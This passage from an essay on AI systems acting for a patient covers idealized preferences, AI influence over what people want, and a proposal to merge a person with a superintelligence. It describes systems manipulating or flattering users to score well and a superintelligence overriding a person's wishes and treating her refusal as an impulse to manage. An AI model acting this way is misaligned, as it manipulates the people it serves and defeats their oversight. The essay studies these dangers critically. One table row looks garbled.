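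In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks why a theory that bases value on people's responses should use improved responses at all. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries before trusting it, because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with good batteries tracks it better. But if the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and new batteries wouldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if the patient's preferences determine what is good for her, there seems to be nothing for her improved preferences to track more accurately. If they do track something, what is good for her doesn't depend on her preferences.

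Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* with a defense of informed preferences. Someone who has never tried pineapple might love it, and a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart may not know that they are incompatible. Information helps because it gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is for or against, so that her preference is about the real marriage and not an imaginary one. Enoch was not persuaded, and answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

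Sobel's reply seems fairly convincing, but it supports only a limited kind of idealisation. If the patient imagines nursing homes as they were fifty years ago, the system has a reason to act on what she would think after visiting a modern one. But if she visits one, fully understands it and still prefers B, the system has no misunderstanding left to correct. It could still predict that some longer course of reflection would change her mind, but many other courses might also change it, and lead her to different conclusions.

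### Preferences that the system changes

A system that manages someone's life will also change what she wants, whether or not anyone intends it to. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, letting the system's actions affect the person's preferences as well as her surroundings. They assume the system knows exactly what those preferences are and how they would change, so any remaining difficulty isn't due to ignorance.

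In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He doesn't want to see them, but seeing some would make him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. The first one scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores 100 by his new preferences. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead.

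The patient's treatment could have a similar effect. Suppose she now values only the years she can live independently, and still would after treatment B, but after treatment A she would get used to living in a nursing home and come to value every year equally.

| Preferences that score the choice | A | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 4 | 7 | B |
| Those she would end up with after each treatment | 12 | 7 | A |
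| Those she would end up with after A | 12 | 8 | A |

(The middle row compares years of life with independent years, as though they were worth the same to two different versions of her.)

If the system uses the preferences the person would end up with, it has a reason to make her easy to please. Training methods in which people rate an answer after reading it have this problem, because a model can score well by persuading or flattering them. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses the related danger that an agent still learning its values may manipulate the learning process to suit the values it already has.

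Using the preferences she has now also has problems, although it looks safer. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way, even if he later starts to have doubts. This approach can also make someone miserable. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate being one, but a system that followed his original ambition would make him a poet and keep encouraging him for the rest of his life.

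Their most cautious proposal is that the system act only in ways that every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing. The patient's outcome then depends on what would happen without the system. If she would have had B, the system can't switch her to A, because her present self would object. If the hospital would have given her A by default, the system can't switch her to B, because the person she would have become after A would object. The rule prevents some harm, but it gives a lot of power to whoever set the default.

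Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks bad influence or is too cautious to be useful in many cases. Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short-sighted system can't carry out a slow campaign of persuasion, but it may show people clickbait because it ignores the trust it will lose later.

The same scores can describe good and bad influence. A physiotherapist might push a patient through exercises that she hates at first and later values, and a cult might do the same with its rituals. Most people would approve of the physiotherapist and not the cult, even if both sets of scores were identical. The two cases differ in things the scores don't measure, such as whether she was told the truth and could have left.

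A promising approach is to ask the patient beforehand which kinds of influence she accepts. She might want the system to show her evidence about nursing homes but not to frighten her or wear her down. Carroll and colleagues say that adding such preferences to their model may help identify legitimate influence. This wouldn't settle every case. In another of their examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Refusing would overrule what she is asking for now, but agreeing would make her earlier instruction pointless. The case for refusing seems stronger if she foresaw this moment when she gave the instruction, and weaker if she has since learned something relevant.

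### A person and a superintelligence as one being

These conflicts might disappear if the patient and the system became a single being. *Third-order cognition as a model of superintelligence*, an essay published on LessWrong in August 2025, proposes something similar, a mind with three layers: instinct, the human ability to monitor one's own thoughts, and a superintelligent layer above both. The top layer would identify with the person, exchange signals with her, and work in ways she couldn't understand. One sign of this would be that it could predict her thoughts better than she could.

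The author distinguishes a mere coalition from a true single being, which must meet five conditions. The essay also suggests how technology might satisfy each one:

| Condition | Meaning | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
| Agency permeability | Every layer can influence what the being does, and be influenced by it | A two-way link between brain and computer |
| Normative closure | The being has a single standpoint about what it wants | Training on the person's past choices, plus joint deliberation |
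| Persistence conditions | There are criteria for remaining the same being through change | A digital identity tied to the person's body |
| Boundary conditions | Clear rules say what belongs to the being | The person, plus any computing that passes a security check |
| Homeostatic unity | All the parts share one self-maintenance goal | Signals from the person's body feed the superintelligence's reward |

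By these standards, a company and its employee are not one being. The employee may need more time off than the company wants to give, so the two have neither a single standpoint nor a shared goal of self-maintenance. The author hopes that a superintelligence joined to a person would value human life because a human life would be part of its own.

The essay argues that the person wouldn't lose control, because control would only move between layers of the same whole, much as people don't consciously control their heartbeat. An appendix contains an objection to this, written by OpenAI's research tool o3 Deep Research. The conscious mind is the more capable part in the heartbeat comparison, but the person would be the less capable part of the proposed union. If the superintelligence decided it knew best about the person's health or happiness, it might override their wishes "for their own good",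 and they might not notice or be able to resist. The author admits to having no good answer to this objection.

This concession matters because the union could remove a protection the patient has as a separate person. In the off-switch game, her refusal is evidence that the plan is bad for her. Inside a single being, the top layer could treat the same refusal as an impulse to manage, the way a dieter treats a craving for cake.

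The conditions don't prevent this. Normative closure requires a single standpoint, but the patient and the superintelligence could reach one by compromise or by either persuading the other. Training on her past choices would help only if those choices revealed what she values, and she may have made few choices like this one. A reward based on signals from her body could make matters worse, because a patient sedated in a nursing home might have a good pulse and blood pressure.

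A shared goal of self-maintenance doesn't settle the choice of treatment either. Suppose the patient and the superintelligence both want the being to survive, and its survival depends on hers. If they want the longest expected life, they should choose A. If they want the best chance of being alive on a particular date, the choice depends on the date, as it would for the patient alone. They should choose B if the date is five years away and A if it is ten. The paper's example of a shared goal includes "personal welfare" as well as biological survival, which again raises the question of how much her independence is worth.

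The goal might not even require the patient to survive. A person who loses a limb is still the same person, and a much larger being might likewise remain the same being after losing its human body, especially if most of its memory and planning were elsewhere. The designers could rule this out by making her life essential to the being's identity. The superintelligence would then have a strong reason to keep her alive, even if that meant twenty years in a nursing home when she would rather have had seven good years at home.
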